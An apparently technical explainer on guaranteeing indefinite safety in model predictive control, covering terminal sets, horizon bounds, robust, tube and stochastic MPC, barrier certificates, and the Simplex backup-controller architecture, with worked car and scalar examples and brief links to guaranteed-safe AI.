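In a harder test, the satellite's telescope had to point at least 20 degrees away from one direction, as it would to avoid a bright object. Preparation took about four and a half minutes. All 100 simulated turns from random starts inside the set reached the target without breaking the constraint, and the slowest decision took 0.08 milliseconds.

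These results are good evidence for the method's speed but weaker evidence for its safety in orbit. The simulation used exactly the same model of the satellite as the controller. The proof assumes that the controller updates continuously, but in the simulation it updated ten times a second. The set is valid for only one target attitude, and the timings come from a desktop computer rather than a satellite's processor.

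### When a learned set is not invariant

Lunardi and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the highest joint speed at which a three-joint robot arm can still come to rest without breaking a limit. The learned set contains the states whose speed is below this estimate minus a safety margin.

Such a set can contain only safe states and still not be control-invariant. Suppose a network learned the car's kernel correctly, except that at speed 8 it required a gap of 22 metres when 20 is enough. From a gap of 30 at speed 10, the only safe input is full braking, which leads to a gap of 20 at speed 8. That state is safe, but the learned set excludes it. A one-step planner using this set could keep the car at speed 10 as the gap shrinks from 40 to 30, and would then have no feasible plan.

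The car would be fine if it braked anyway, since one more step would return it to the set, with a gap of 12 and a speed of 6. Lunardi and colleagues call a set N-step control-invariant if the system can, from any state in the set, either stay in it or return to it within N steps, without breaking a constraint on the way. The car's flawed set satisfies this weaker condition with N = 2.

Their controller, receding-constraint MPC, relies on the weaker condition. If the current plan puts the state in the learned set at step r, the next plan must do so at step r − 1, which is always possible because the controller can follow the rest of the old plan. A penalty also pushes the last state of each plan towards the set. When the last state reaches the set, the requirement moves back to the end of the horizon. If it does not reach the set in time, the controller abandons the task and calculates a trajectory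 that brings the arm to rest. Lunardi and colleagues prove that the controller is recursively feasible if the set is N-step control-invariant and the penalty is large enough. They could not verify that their learned set is N-step control-invariant, and they note that finding such a set is as hard as finding an ordinary control-invariant set.

They simulated 100 tasks with each of five controllers. The arm had to reach a position close to the limit of its first joint.

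| Controller | Tasks completed | Failures, 2% margin | Failures, 10% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No terminal set | 69 | 31 | 31 |
| Penalty for ending outside the learned set | 69 | 31 | 31 |
| The same penalty, with safe abort | 70 | 19 | 8 |
| Learned set as a strict terminal constraint, with safe abort | 70 | 22 | 9 |
| Receding constraint, with safe abort | 77 | 5 | 3 |

The remaining tasks ended in a successful abort. Adding the learned set as a penalty prevented no failures. Even with the set as a strict constraint, there were still 22 failures at the small margin, although the arm's motion matched the model exactly. A truly control-invariant set and a reliable solver would have resulted in no failures.

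The best controller's results are also optimistic, because the simulation assumed that it always calculated its stopping trajectory within the required 5-millisecond step, even though the slowest calculation took 80 milliseconds.

*Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control* extends this idea with a controller that solves many planning problems at once, each requiring the state to be in the learned set at a different step of the horizon. The controller then follows the plan that meets this requirement at the latest step. The tests used a 35-step horizon and 500 simulations per controller on the same kind of arm.

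Raising the safety margin from 2% to 15% reduced the parallel controller's task failure rate from 13.4% to 1.8%. The share of abort attempts that failed to stop the arm safely fell from 91% to 37%. A stopping trajectory exists from every state that truly belongs to the set, so these failed aborts came either from states that the network wrongly included or from the solver missing a trajectory.

The parallel controller's main advantage over the receding-constraint controller was that it completed more tasks, by 4 percentage points at a 2% margin, 8.2 at 10% and 11.6 at 15%. It failed slightly more often at the two smaller margins and 0.6 points less often at the largest. The paper's introduction gives larger gains, up to 21% more completed tasks and up to 6% fewer failures, while its conclusion gives 13% and 5%. Two of the variants that needed only four processor cores still outperformed the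 receding-constraint controller. All the simulations again assumed that a stopping trajectory would be ready within 5 milliseconds, which the software could not yet achieve.

A learned set can make a controller much safer, but it does not guarantee safety indefinitely, which is the purpose of a terminal set. That guarantee requires either proving that the set is control-invariant or checking a complete stopping plan while the system runs.

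### Planning far enough ahead

Many designers avoid the problem by leaving out the terminal set. Chen and Allgöwer described this in 1998 as the usual form of nonlinear MPC in applications.

The scalar system shows how a longer horizon can help. Let the stage cost be x² + u², with no terminal set or terminal cost, and let the initial state be 0.9.

- With a horizon of 1, the input cannot affect any state whose cost the planner counts, so the cheapest input is 0. The state moves to 1.8, 3.6 and 7.2, after which no permitted plan exists.
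- With a horizon of 2, the cheapest first input is −0.9, which returns the state to 0.9. It stays there forever, safe but no closer to the target.
- With a horizon of 3, the state moves to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and then halves at every step.

A horizon of 3 works for every start strictly between −1 and 1. The cost function replaces the terminal set because it penalizes states far from the target, and the horizon is long enough for those penalties to affect the plan.

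Boccia and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear dynamics that some linear rule can stabilize. They assume that the set of permitted states and inputs is convex, closed and bounded, with the target in its interior. They also assume that the cost is quadratic and grows at least in proportion to the squared distance from the target. Under these assumptions, for any closed set of states strictly inside the viability kernel, there is a horizon N such that MPC with that horizon, or any longer one, remains feasible forever from all those states and brings the system to the target.

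A long enough horizon can replace a terminal set because a plan with bounded cost cannot stay away from the target for long. Suppose a linear rule works without breaking any constraint in some neighbourhood of the target. Let C be an upper limit on the total cost of reaching the target from the chosen states, and let M be the smallest cost of a step outside that neighbourhood. A plan that costs at most C can spend at most C/M steps outside the neighbourhood, so if the horizon is longer than that, the plan must enter it, and from there a safe continuation exists.

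The proof also gives a horizon that is certain to be enough. Let γ be a number such that, near the target, the total future cost is at most γ times the smallest possible cost of the current step, and let β be the larger of C/M and γ. One condition is that C((β − 1)/β)ᴺ⁻¹ is less than M, and the other is

β²((β − 1)/β)ᴺ < 1.

For the scalar system and a start at 0.9, C is about 5 and M about 0.38, so β is about 13 and the conditions require 65 steps. For a start at 0.99, they require about 200. The controller needs only three. *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints* (Perez, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) also describes the horizon bounds from this line of work as typically very large. Designers can find a shorter horizon by trial and error, as Chen and Allgöwer did for one of their comparison controllers, but then the proof no longer applies.

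The necessary horizon also depends on the cost function. If the scalar system's cost is x² + 100u², a five-step planner uses the input so little that the state drifts away from the target even when it starts close by, and the horizon must be at least six steps. Grüne notes that a careful choice of cost function can shorten the horizon considerably. Lunardi and colleagues object that doing without a terminal set requires particular conditions on the cost function, so it does not work for arbitrary ones. The function that rewarded the car for closing the gap quickly is an example, because nothing in it steered the car towards a safe state.

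The horizon can also grow rapidly as the starting states approach the edge of the kernel. In the scalar system, a state just below 1 moves away from the edge slowly, because its distance from 1 only doubles at each step. At exactly 1, the system can stay there forever but never reach the target, so the theorem covers only sets strictly inside the kernel. If the cost of reaching the target is bounded over the whole kernel, one horizon is enough for all of it. Boccia and colleagues' two-variable example has this property, because the system can reach the target from anywhere in the kernel within six steps.

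### The dispute over terminal constraints

The theorem guarantees safety from states inside the kernel, but a planner without a terminal set cannot tell whether it is starting from one. Suppose the scalar system starts at 1.005. With the best possible input, its distance above 1 doubles at every step:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 1.005 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.16 | 2.28 | 6.12 | 11.24 |

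A ten-step check accepts a start of 1.005, since its limit is 1.0088, but the system is certain to break the constraint at step 11. An eleven-step check would reject 1.005 but still accept 1.004. Rejecting every start above 1.000001 would take a 24-step check, and no finite number of steps is enough to reject every start above 1.

This does not contradict the theorem, because 1.005 lies outside the kernel. Applying the theorem requires first showing that the starting state lies inside the kernel, and a feasible ten-step plan shows this only if it ends in a control-invariant terminal set.

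David Mayne, a co-author of the standard MPC textbook, defended terminal conditions in a 2013 paper that both Boccia and colleagues and Perez and colleagues cite. He supported combining a terminal cost with a terminal constraint, explicit or implicit, and argued that a controller cannot meet some design requirements without such a constraint. Because he allows implicit constraints, his position is closer to that of work on MPC without terminal constraints, where proofs often show that the plans enter a suitable region anyway.

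Perez and colleagues' own method is a clear case. Their planner looks N + M steps ahead and multiplies the cost of the last M steps by a weight λ. Let Ω be a region around the target from which a planner with horizon M already works, defined as the states where the best M-step cost is at most β (a different quantity from the β in the horizon formula). Let d be the smallest cost of a single step outside Ω. Perez and colleagues prove that if the best plan is outside Ω after N steps, it was never in Ω before that. Each of the first N steps then costs at least d, and the weighted tail costs more than λβ. So if the total cost of the best plan is at most

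Nd + λβ,

the state after N steps must be in Ω, even though no constraint requires it.

This gives the user a test that a plain finite-horizon check does not provide. Before starting, the controller calculates the cost of its best plan and compares it with the threshold. If the cost is low enough, the system will stay feasible forever and converge to the target. For the scalar system, the test would reject the starting state 1.005 at any weight, because no plan from there reaches a region inside the kernel.

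Perez and colleagues prove that a larger λ certifies more states. With a large enough λ, the test accepts every state from which N steps can bring the system strictly inside Ω. But the cost of the resulting behaviour is only guaranteed to be within a factor of λ of the best possible. In their example, N = 10, M = 6, and the second of two state variables follows the same doubling rule as the scalar system. They increased λ from about 1.3 to 10,000, and at that upper value the performance guarantee means very little.

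This method also needs a set. To calculate β in the example, Perez and colleagues found the largest ellipsoid in which a linear rule breaks no constraint, much as Chen and Allgöwer did. The certified region always lies inside the set of states that a planner with the same N would accept if Ω were an explicit terminal constraint. Schulze Darup and Cannon (2015), in *A missing link between nonlinear MPC schemes with guaranteed stability*, connect the two approaches more directly by using terminal sets and costs to calculate a sufficient horizon for MPC without them. Leaving out the constraint can simplify the problem that the controller solves at each step, but in both methods the designer still has to find a set to prove that the horizon is long enough.

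## Allowing for disturbances, model error and chance

The guarantees so far assume a model that predicts the next state exactly. Real systems deviate from their models because of wind, worn parts, wrong parameters and other people's decisions. A designer can bound these deviations and plan for the worst case within the bound, which keeps the guarantee indefinite but shrinks the set of safe states. Alternatively, the designer can estimate how likely the deviations are and limit the probability of failure. That limit usually weakens over time, and whether it can hold forever depends, again, on an invariant set.

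### Where the basic proof breaks

The disturbance w takes values in a set W, and the system evolves as x⁺ = f(x, u, w). The proof of recursive feasibility relied on the system reaching the predicted state x(1). A disturbance moves it to a different state, from which the remaining inputs may break a constraint or miss the terminal set.

Disturbances can also invalidate the terminal set. Baldivieso Monasterios and Trodden (2019), in *Model predictive control of linear systems with preview information*, point out that a set can be control-invariant without a disturbance and lose that property with one, even if the disturbance is constant. With a disturbance added, the earlier scalar system becomes x⁺ = 2x + u + w, where the input must stay between −1 and 1, the state must stay between −10 and 10, and |w| is at most δ. Without disturbances, its kernel is the interval from −1 to 1. If δ is 0.1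 and the state starts at 0.95, the best input is −1, but a disturbance of 0.1 at every step still moves the state to 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.7, 2.5, 4.1, 7.3 and then 13.7, which violates the constraint.

The proof needs a stronger kind of terminal set. A set S of permitted states is robust control-invariant if, for every x in S, there is a u in U such that f(x, u, w) lies in S for every w in W. The controller must choose one input that works for every disturbance in W. Dimitri Bertsekas studied this problem in a 1972 paper, *Infinite Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control*.

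For the scalar system, suppose S is the interval from −b to b. At its upper edge, the best input and the worst disturbance give a next state of 2b − 1 + δ, which is at most b only if b ≤ 1 − δ. The interval must also be wide enough to contain the disturbance's spread, so b ≥ δ. Both conditions can hold only if δ ≤ 0.5, in which case the largest robust set is |x| ≤ 1 − δ. If δ is above 0.5, no robust set exists, however wide the permitted range.

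The car example shows that the kind of disturbance can matter as much as its size. Suppose ice can carry a moving car up to 1 extra metre towards the wall in each step. A car at speed v takes v/2 steps to stop, so the gap it needs rises from v(v + 2)/4 to v(v + 4)/4, or from 30 to 35 metres at speed 10. If a parked car can slide as well, no gap is large enough, because a car that slides a metre every step eventually reaches the wall.

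Forecasting the disturbance can help, as when a wind turbine uses laser sensors to predict gusts. Baldivieso Monasterios and Trodden put the forecast into the model and move the terminal set to the equilibrium that the last forecast value implies. In their examples, this enlarged the region from which the controller worked. But their guarantee requires a limit on how much the forecast can change from one step to the next.

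The same approach appears in guaranteed-safe AI. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model could give a set of possible behaviours for each person instead of a single prediction, and that the verifier would check the specification against every behaviour in the set. If the sets are large enough, the model allows everything the real system can do, which makes it a sound overapproximation. If they are too large, the verifier can't prove that the specification holds, as with a δ above 0.5. It is also harder to justify a bound on the behaviour of a society than on that of a motor.

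### Planning with a tube

A planner that fixes all its inputs in advance must allow for errors that build up. In the scalar system, each step doubles the existing error and adds at most δ, so after N steps the error can reach δ(2ᴺ − 1). With δ = 0.1, this is 3.1 after five steps and 102.3 after ten, far more than the whole permitted range.

That calculation leaves out the new measurement of the state that the controller takes before each input. Suppose the controller plans with the rule u = −2x + v, where only v is fixed in advance. The rule cancels the doubled state, which leaves x⁺ = v + w, so the error never exceeds δ. This works as long as the rule gives inputs between −1 and 1. When v = 0, the state must therefore stay between −0.5 and 0.5.

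| Disturbance bound δ | Error after 5 steps, fixed inputs | Error after 10 steps, fixed inputs | Error with feedback near the origin | Largest robust set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.31 | 10.23 | 0.01 | ±0.99 |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 102.3 | 0.1 | ±0.9 |
| 0.3 | 9.3 | 306.9 | 0.3 | ±0.7 |
| 0.5 | 15.5 | 511.5 | 0.5 | ±0.5 |
| 0.6 | 18.6 | 613.8 | no lasting bound | none |

Tube MPC plans with a feedback rule of this kind. It plans a sequence of sets, called the tube, that contains every path the disturbances could produce, rather than a single predicted path. Parsi, Iannelli and Smith (2020) describe a version for linear systems in *Active exploration in adaptive model predictive control*.

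1. Before operation, the designer chooses a stabilizing feedback rule Kx and a basic shape for the sets.
2. At each step, the controller measures the state and picks a first set that contains it.
3. It chooses corrections v(0), …, v(N−1), so that the input at each step of the plan will be Kx + v. It also chooses the position and size of each later set, which must contain every state that any disturbance could produce from any point in the set before.
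4. Every state in every set must satisfy the constraints, and so must the input that the rule would apply there.
5. The last set must lie inside a terminal set that is robustly invariant under the rule Kx.
6. The controller applies Kx + v(0) and starts again from the new measurement.

The proof of recursive feasibility then works much as before. The second set of the old tube contains every state the disturbance could produce, so the new state lies in it. The controller can therefore keep the rest of the tube and use the robust terminal set to add one more set at the end.

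In the scalar system with δ = 0.1, suppose the state is 0.7. The controller sets v = 0.4, which makes the input −1, and the next state will lie between 0.3 and 0.5. From any state in that range, v = 0 gives an input between −1 and −0.6, and the following state will lie between −0.1 and 0.1. The interval from −0.1 to 0.1 is robustly invariant under u = −2x, so the tube is complete after two steps. With a long enough horizon, the same method works from any starting state strictly between −0.9 and 0.9.

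A drawback of using a tube is that the middle of each set must stay some distance from the constraints. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, identify this tightening as the main way robust control obtains worst-case guarantees. They instead train reinforcement-learning agents with a penalty for failure and a reward for keeping their choice of actions random. States with few safe actions offer little of this reward, so the agents avoid them. In experiments, the agents coped with stronger noise in their actions than they had encountered in training, but these results give no bound on the worst case.

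### Learning the model while staying feasible

Part of what a designer treats as disturbance often comes from not knowing a fixed quantity, such as a vehicle's mass. Adaptive MPC treats that quantity as an unknown parameter θ, separate from the disturbance, and narrows its range of possible values during operation.

The controller in *Dual adaptive MPC using an exact set-membership reformulation* (Parsi, Liu and colleagues, 2022) starts with a set of parameter values that contains the true one. After each measurement, it removes the values that could not have produced that measurement under any permitted disturbance. Suppose the scalar system is x⁺ = ax + u + w, where a is between 1.5 and 2.5 and δ is 0.1. The largest set that is robust for all these values of a is ±0.6. If the controller applies u = −1 at x = 0.5 and then measures 0.05, a must lie between 1.9 and 2.3, so the robust set grows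 to about ±0.69.

Learning does not make the control problem infeasible, because the new set of models always lies inside the old one. A tube that was valid for every model in the old set is also valid for every model in the new set, so the controller can still use the rest of its previous plan.

The guarantee depends on the disturbance bound being correct. Suppose a is really 2 and the designer has assumed disturbances of at most 0.1 in size, but one of −0.2 occurs. From x = 0.5 with input −1, the state moves to −0.2. The controller's upper bound on a becomes 1.8, which rules out the true value. It would then accept states up to about 1.12, although a system with a = 2 and disturbances of 0.2 can be kept safe only from states up to 0.8.

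A controller also learns little when it performs well. In the example, one measurement confines a to a range of width 0.2/|x|. That width is 0.4 at x = 0.5 but 2 at x = 0.1, which is twice the width of the original range. The 2020 controller therefore plans two tubes. It enforces the constraints on the first, which covers all the remaining models. The second predicts how much the next measurement will narrow the range of models and affects only the objective function. If this prediction is wrong, the controller may waste effort, but its plan is still safe. The 2022 version calculates the narrowing exactly, because the earlier approximation overestimated how much the controller would learn.

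Nonlinear systems make model updates harder. Most methods centre the tube on a path predicted with one nominal parameter value, so changing that value can invalidate the old plan. Sasfi, Zeilinger and Köhler (2022), in *Robust adaptive MPC using control contraction metrics*, report that most earlier methods therefore restrict the shape of the parameter set, for example to balls or cubes. Their method removes this restriction by letting the planner choose the nominal value together with the control inputs. They tested it on a simulated quadrotor.

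### Risks that add up over time

Sometimes nobody can justify a bound on the disturbance, or the only justifiable bound is so large that no robust set exists. The designer can then try to limit the probability of failure.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps, where ε limits the probability that the world model is wrong at each step. With ε = 0.001 a day, the bound falls to 0.69 after a year and 0.03 after ten. To keep it at 0.99 for ten years, ε would have to be about 1 in 360,000 a day. The formula holds only if ε limits the risk at each step given that the model has been right so far. If ε limits only the overall risk at each step, the guaranteed bound is 1 − nε, which for ε = 0.001 is 0.635 after a year and zero after 1,000 days.

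A falling bound does not prove that failure will happen, since the true risk may be smaller than ε. But if the steps are independent and each has the same nonzero risk, failure is eventually certain. More generally, if the steps are independent and step i has risk pᵢ < 1, the probability of surviving forever is the infinite product (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…, which is above zero exactly when the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite.

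Because 1 − p is never more than e⁻ᵖ, the product is at most e raised to minus the sum, so it goes to zero if the sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite, the risks after some step add up to less than one half, so the probability of surviving all of those later steps is more than one half. The probability of surviving the finitely many earlier steps is above zero, so the whole product is also above zero.

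| Risk on day i | Survives one year | Survives ten years | Survives forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 every day | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.001 in the first year, halving each year | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 0.001/i | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |

The system in the last row has by far the best first decade, but it is certain to fail eventually, because the sum of 1/i grows without limit, though very slowly. A designer cannot use an operating record to distinguish such a system from one that has a real chance of lasting forever, so they need a reason to expect the risk to keep falling fast enough. For AI systems, Dalrymple and colleagues warn that the inputs are likely to shift over time, partly because powerful AI itself creates unprecedented situations.

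When the risk does fall fast enough, a finite check can support an indefinite guarantee. In the second row, the risks after the tenth year add up to about 0.0007, so a designer could check ten years and add that amount to the risk found. *Unbounded-Time Safety Verification of Stochastic Differential Dynamics* (2020) uses this idea for systems in continuous time. The method first proves that the probability of failing after a time T shrinks exponentially as T grows, then solves the problem up to a suitable T.

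### When a system can stay safe forever

Gaussian noise has no largest value, so if w in the scalar system is Gaussian, it eventually drives the state out of any bounded set. The controller can do no better than aim for the middle of the set at each step, and a large enough disturbance will still carry the state outside. The probability of this may be tiny, but it stays above some fixed positive number at every step, so the sum of these probabilities over time is infinite. With a standard deviation of 0.25, for example, the probability that the next state is outside ±1 is at least 6 in 100,000, whatever the input. The probability of staying inside for 100,000 steps is below 0.2%.

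Tkachev and Abate (2012), in *Characterization and computation of infinite-horizon specifications over Markov processes*, give a general result. It concerns systems whose next state depends at random on the current state alone, such as a plant with a fixed controller. A non-empty set is absorbing if a system that starts in it stays in it at the next step with probability 1, and therefore stays forever. The theorem has two conditions:

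- The safe set must be compact, which for ordinary numerical states means closed and bounded.
- The probabilities for the next state must vary continuously with the current state, in the sense that mathematicians call weak continuity.

Under these conditions, the probability of staying in the safe set forever is zero from every starting state if and only if the safe set contains no absorbing set.

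The proof resembles the backward calculation of the viability kernel. Let Aₙ be the set of safe states from which the system is certain to stay safe for n steps. These sets can only shrink as n grows. If none of them is empty, compactness and continuity ensure that some states belong to all of them, and those states form an absorbing set. If Aₘ is empty for some m, every starting state has a positive probability of failing within m steps. Compactness and continuity then ensure that, for some ρ below 1, the probability of staying safe for m steps is at most ρ from every starting state. The probability of staying safe for km steps is therefore at most ρᵏ, which tends to zero as k grows.

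If the safe set is not compact, a system can have a positive probability of staying safe forever even without an absorbing set. Suppose the safe states are all the numbers from zero upwards, and the state rises by 1 at each step plus Gaussian noise. The safe set contains no absorbing set, because a large enough disturbance could take any state below zero. But the state tends to move further from zero, so the risk of leaving the safe set shrinks quickly enough at each step that the system has a positive probability of never leaving. In a bounded safe set, the state cannot keep moving away from the edge.

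A system with Gaussian noise can stay safe forever if the noise vanishes at some state. In one of Tkachev and Abate's examples, the next state is x⁺ = μx + σxξ, where ξ is standard Gaussian noise, and the safe set runs from −1 to 1. The noise vanishes at x = 0, so that point is absorbing. With μ and σ both equal to 0.5, the state tends to shrink, and from every start strictly inside the safe set it has a positive probability of staying there forever. With σ = 2, the state eventually leaves from every start except zero. An absorbing set is necessary for lasting safety, but its existence does not guarantee that other states can reach it.

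Tkachev and Abate also consider a system that has some chance of staying safe forever, and add at every step a probability δ of a random jump that might land outside the safe set. They show that the probability of staying safe forever then drops to zero from every starting state, however small δ is. A model fitted only to data cannot rule out such a small change, so data alone cannot establish that a system has a chance of staying safe forever. The designer needs a structural reason, such as a brake that holds a parked car still.

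Tkachev, Mereacre and colleagues (2014) obtain a similar result for systems whose controller chooses among actions, in *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes*. The safe set must contain a weakly absorbing set, in which some action at every state keeps the system inside with probability 1. They also show that long finite checks can mislead completely. In their example, a system at state 0 can jump to any whole number above 1, after which its state falls by one at each step until it reaches 1, which counts as failure. A large enough jump postpones failure beyond any finite horizon, so a check of any length finds the start perfectly safe, even though every jump eventually leads to failure.

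A probabilistic approach can also leave much of the worst-case requirement in place. In *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) consider continuous dynamics, a compact safe set, and independent disturbances that can come arbitrarily close to any value in a compact set W. They prove that some state has a positive probability of staying safe forever if and only if the safe set contains a robust invariant set. If w in the scalar system is equally likely to take any value between −0.6 and 0.6, no robust invariant set exists, so under any continuous control rule the state is certain to leave the permitted range eventually, wherever it starts.

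Wu and colleagues use the theorem to split an indefinite guarantee into two parts. First, they find a robust invariant set from the dynamics and the range of the disturbances, without knowing how likely each disturbance is. They then use a finite sample of disturbances to find a larger set of states from which the system is likely to stay safe and reach the robust set within a limited time. The result gives a minimum probability of staying safe forever, along with a confidence level that accounts for the chance of an unrepresentative sample. The robust set acts as a terminal set, so once the system reaches it, safety no longer depends on chance.

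Finding such a set used to be a serious obstacle. The 2021 survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* reported that the literature offered no computational method for finding absorbing sets in continuous systems. For systems with polynomial dynamics, Wu and colleagues search for a polynomial h that is negative just outside the safe set and satisfies h(f(x, w)) ≥ γh(x) for every safe state x and every disturbance w, with a constant 0 < γ ≤ 1. If h is nonnegative at a safe state, it is also nonnegative at the next step, so the safe states where h is nonnegative, if there are any, form a robust invariant set.

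### Certificates with and without a time limit

A designer can sometimes bound the probability of failure without calculating it, by finding a function B of the state that is never negative, is at least 1 at every unsafe state, and has an expected value at the next step no greater than its current value. B may still rise by chance, but its values over time form a supermartingale, so by Ville's inequality the probability that B ever reaches 1 is at most its starting value, B(x(0)). The probability that the system ever becomes unsafe is therefore also at most B(x(0)), however long it runs.

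In Tkachev and Abate's example with μ = σ = 0.5, B(x) = x² is a certificate because the expected value of x² halves at every step. The probability that x ever leaves the range from −1 to 1 is therefore at most 0.25 if it starts at 0.5, and at most 0.01 if it starts at 0.1. *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024) uses certificates of this kind to bound the safety of systems with neural-network controllers over unlimited time.

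Many systems have no useful certificate of this kind. *Verification of Switched Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates* (2021) notes that the condition presupposes a form of stability and that a suitable function may not exist. A certificate with a starting value below 1 would prove that the system has a positive chance of staying safe forever. Under the conditions of the absorbing-set theorem, this is impossible unless the safe set contains an absorbing set. The scalar system with Gaussian noise therefore has no such certificate.

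The usual alternative lets the expected value of B rise by up to a constant c at each step. B is then called a c-martingale. If B starts at γ or less, the probability of failure within T steps is at most γ + cT, as *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2018) proves for discrete time. With γ = 0.01 and c = 0.0001, the bound is 0.02 after 100 steps and 0.11 after 1,000. After 9,900 steps it reaches 1 and no longer gives any guarantee.

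Another version bounds how quickly the expected safety margin can shrink. Let h be the margin, which is negative when the system is unsafe and never exceeds M. If the expected margin at the next step is always at least α times the current margin, with α between 0 and 1, then the probability of staying safe for K steps from the initial state x(0) is at least (h(x(0))/M)αᴷ, according to *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024). For a system that starts with the largest possible margin and has α = 0.999, the bound is 0.999ᴷ, which is the (1 − ε)ⁿ formula with ε = 0.001 and n = K.

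*On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) connects these methods to dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of the horizon to calculate the exact risk at every state. A martingale-based certificate avoids the full calculation by giving an upper bound on that risk at each step, but the bound may be much higher than the true risk. A bound that has reached 1 may therefore be the result of a poor certificate rather than a dangerous system.

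### What stochastic MPC promises

Stochastic MPC replaces some or all of the hard constraints with chance constraints, which require the system to satisfy a limit with at least a stated probability, such as 99.9% at each step. In *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Time-Varying Linear Systems*, Knaup and Tsiotras (2024) explain that recursive feasibility is hard to establish in this setting, especially with unbounded noise. Whatever the controller plans, a rare disturbance can push the state to a point from which no plan meets the chance constraints.

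*Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Discounted Probabilistic Constraints* (2018) points out that, with unbounded disturbances, a controller cannot in general guarantee both recursive feasibility and constraint satisfaction at every instant. Its method drops the second guarantee and instead limits a discounted sum of the violation probabilities, in which later violations count for less. The limit is adjusted over time so that a plan always exists. If the probability of a violation is 0.001 at every step and each step counts for 1% less than the one before, the discounted sum is only 0.1, but the system will violate the constraint ten times on average over 10,000 steps.

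*Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Indirect Feedback* (2018) splits the state x into a planned part z and an error e. Each new plan starts from the value of z that the previous plan predicted, so the shifted plan always satisfies the constraints, wherever noise has taken the real system. The measured state still influences the choice of plan through the cost. Because the error follows its own linear rule, the designer can calculate its spread in advance and tighten the constraints on z to match. The chance constraints then hold even for unbounded noise that is correlated over time.

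A controller that plans from a predicted state may be planning for a state the system is no longer in. The method in *Stochastic Data-driven Predictive Control of Linear Systems with Sub-Gaussian Disturbances* (2026) therefore plans from the measured state whenever a feasible plan exists from there, and otherwise from the earlier prediction. Its chance constraints hold conditional on the last measurement that allowed a plan. If a gust has since pushed an aircraft close to its limit, the stated 99.9% probability of staying within it was calculated before the gust, and the probability given the aircraft's present position may be much lower.

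Input limits need the same care. If a stochastic controller uses the rule u = −2x on the scalar system and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the computed input goes beyond ±1 about once in 1.7 million steps. A chance constraint on the input permits this, but a motor with a hard limit cannot deliver such an input. Stronger noise makes these inputs more frequent, and a state that the noise pushes well beyond ±1 will probably keep moving away from zero.

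Recursive feasibility therefore guarantees less here than it did for the car. It ensures that the planner always has a solution and that each chance constraint holds with its stated probability. If the system breaks a constraint with probability 0.001 each day, independently of other days, the probability of no violations is 0.69 over one year and 0.03 over ten, even though the controller meets its specification every day. This may be acceptable for a building that is sometimes a little too cold. Where a single violation is catastrophic, the designer still needs a set that the system can reach and never leave.

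## Keeping a checked backup plan at every step

A system can have a lasting safety guarantee even if nobody has computed a terminal set for it. At each moment, it needs a stored sequence of actions that a checker has shown to end safely. The main controller can be a neural network that nobody knows how to verify, as long as every action it takes leaves such a sequence available.

### A main controller, a backup and a switch

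The Simplex architecture pairs a high-performing but unverified main controller with a simpler, verified backup. A switch monitors the state and gives control to the backup before the main controller can take the system into a state from which the backup could not keep it safe. Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan presented the design in 1998 as a way to upgrade control systems safely while they run. A second copy of the main controller would make a poor backup because, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out, learned components are prone to faults that affect every copy at once.

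The pattern is also used outside control engineering. *GURU* (2026), a system of AI agents for engineering and operations, uses learned agents as the main controller, verified algorithms as the backup and a rules engine to switch between them. Proposals for guaranteed-safe AI use the same structure.

The switch must check whether the backup can recover from the next state. Checking only that the next state satisfies the constraints is not enough, because the car at 25 metres and speed 10 passes that check and still crashes. If the backup is full braking, the recoverable states are those with d ≥ v(v + 2)/4. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, note that for linear systems with linear constraints, a designer can calculate a backup and a switch by solving a standard optimization problem. For nonlinear systems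 there is no direct method. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) similarly concludes that the switching rule depends on how well the designer can describe the backup's recoverable region.

### The Black-Box Simplex algorithm

Mehmood and colleagues remove the need to verify the backup controller. Their switch checks each plan that the backup produces, so the backup itself can contain errors. At every step:

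1. The main controller reads the state and proposes one command.
2. The backup controller proposes a sequence that starts with this command and continues with commands of its own, intended to bring the system to safety.
3. The switch uses a model to predict where the sequence leads. It accepts the sequence only if the system would meet every constraint throughout, and would go on meeting them if it repeated the last command forever.
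4. An accepted sequence replaces the stored one. If the switch rejects the sequence or runs out of time, it keeps the stored one.
5. The switch sends the first command of the stored sequence to the system and deletes it from the sequence. If only one command remains, the switch keeps it and repeats it.

Suppose the car's main controller always proposes holding the current speed, and the backup adds full braking followed by a final input of 0. The car starts 50 metres from the wall at speed 10.

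| Gap | Speed | Final gap if the car holds speed, then brakes | Decision | Input applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 10 | accept | 0 |
| 40 | 10 | 0 | accept | 0 |
| 30 | 10 | −10 | reject | −2, from the stored sequence |
| 20 | 8 | −8 | reject | −2, from the stored sequence |
| 12 | 6 | −6 | reject | −2, from the stored sequence |
| 6 | 4 | −4 | reject | −2, from the stored sequence |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | reject | −2, from the stored sequence |
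| 0 | 0 | 0 | accept | 0 |

The sequence the switch accepted at 40 metres saves the car. If the main controller had proposed something acceptable on the way, it would have regained control at once.

A faulty backup makes the car less efficient but not less safe. If the backup had proposed an unsafe sequence at 40 metres, the switch would have rejected that sequence and run the one it had accepted at 50 metres. The car would have stopped 10 metres short of the wall.

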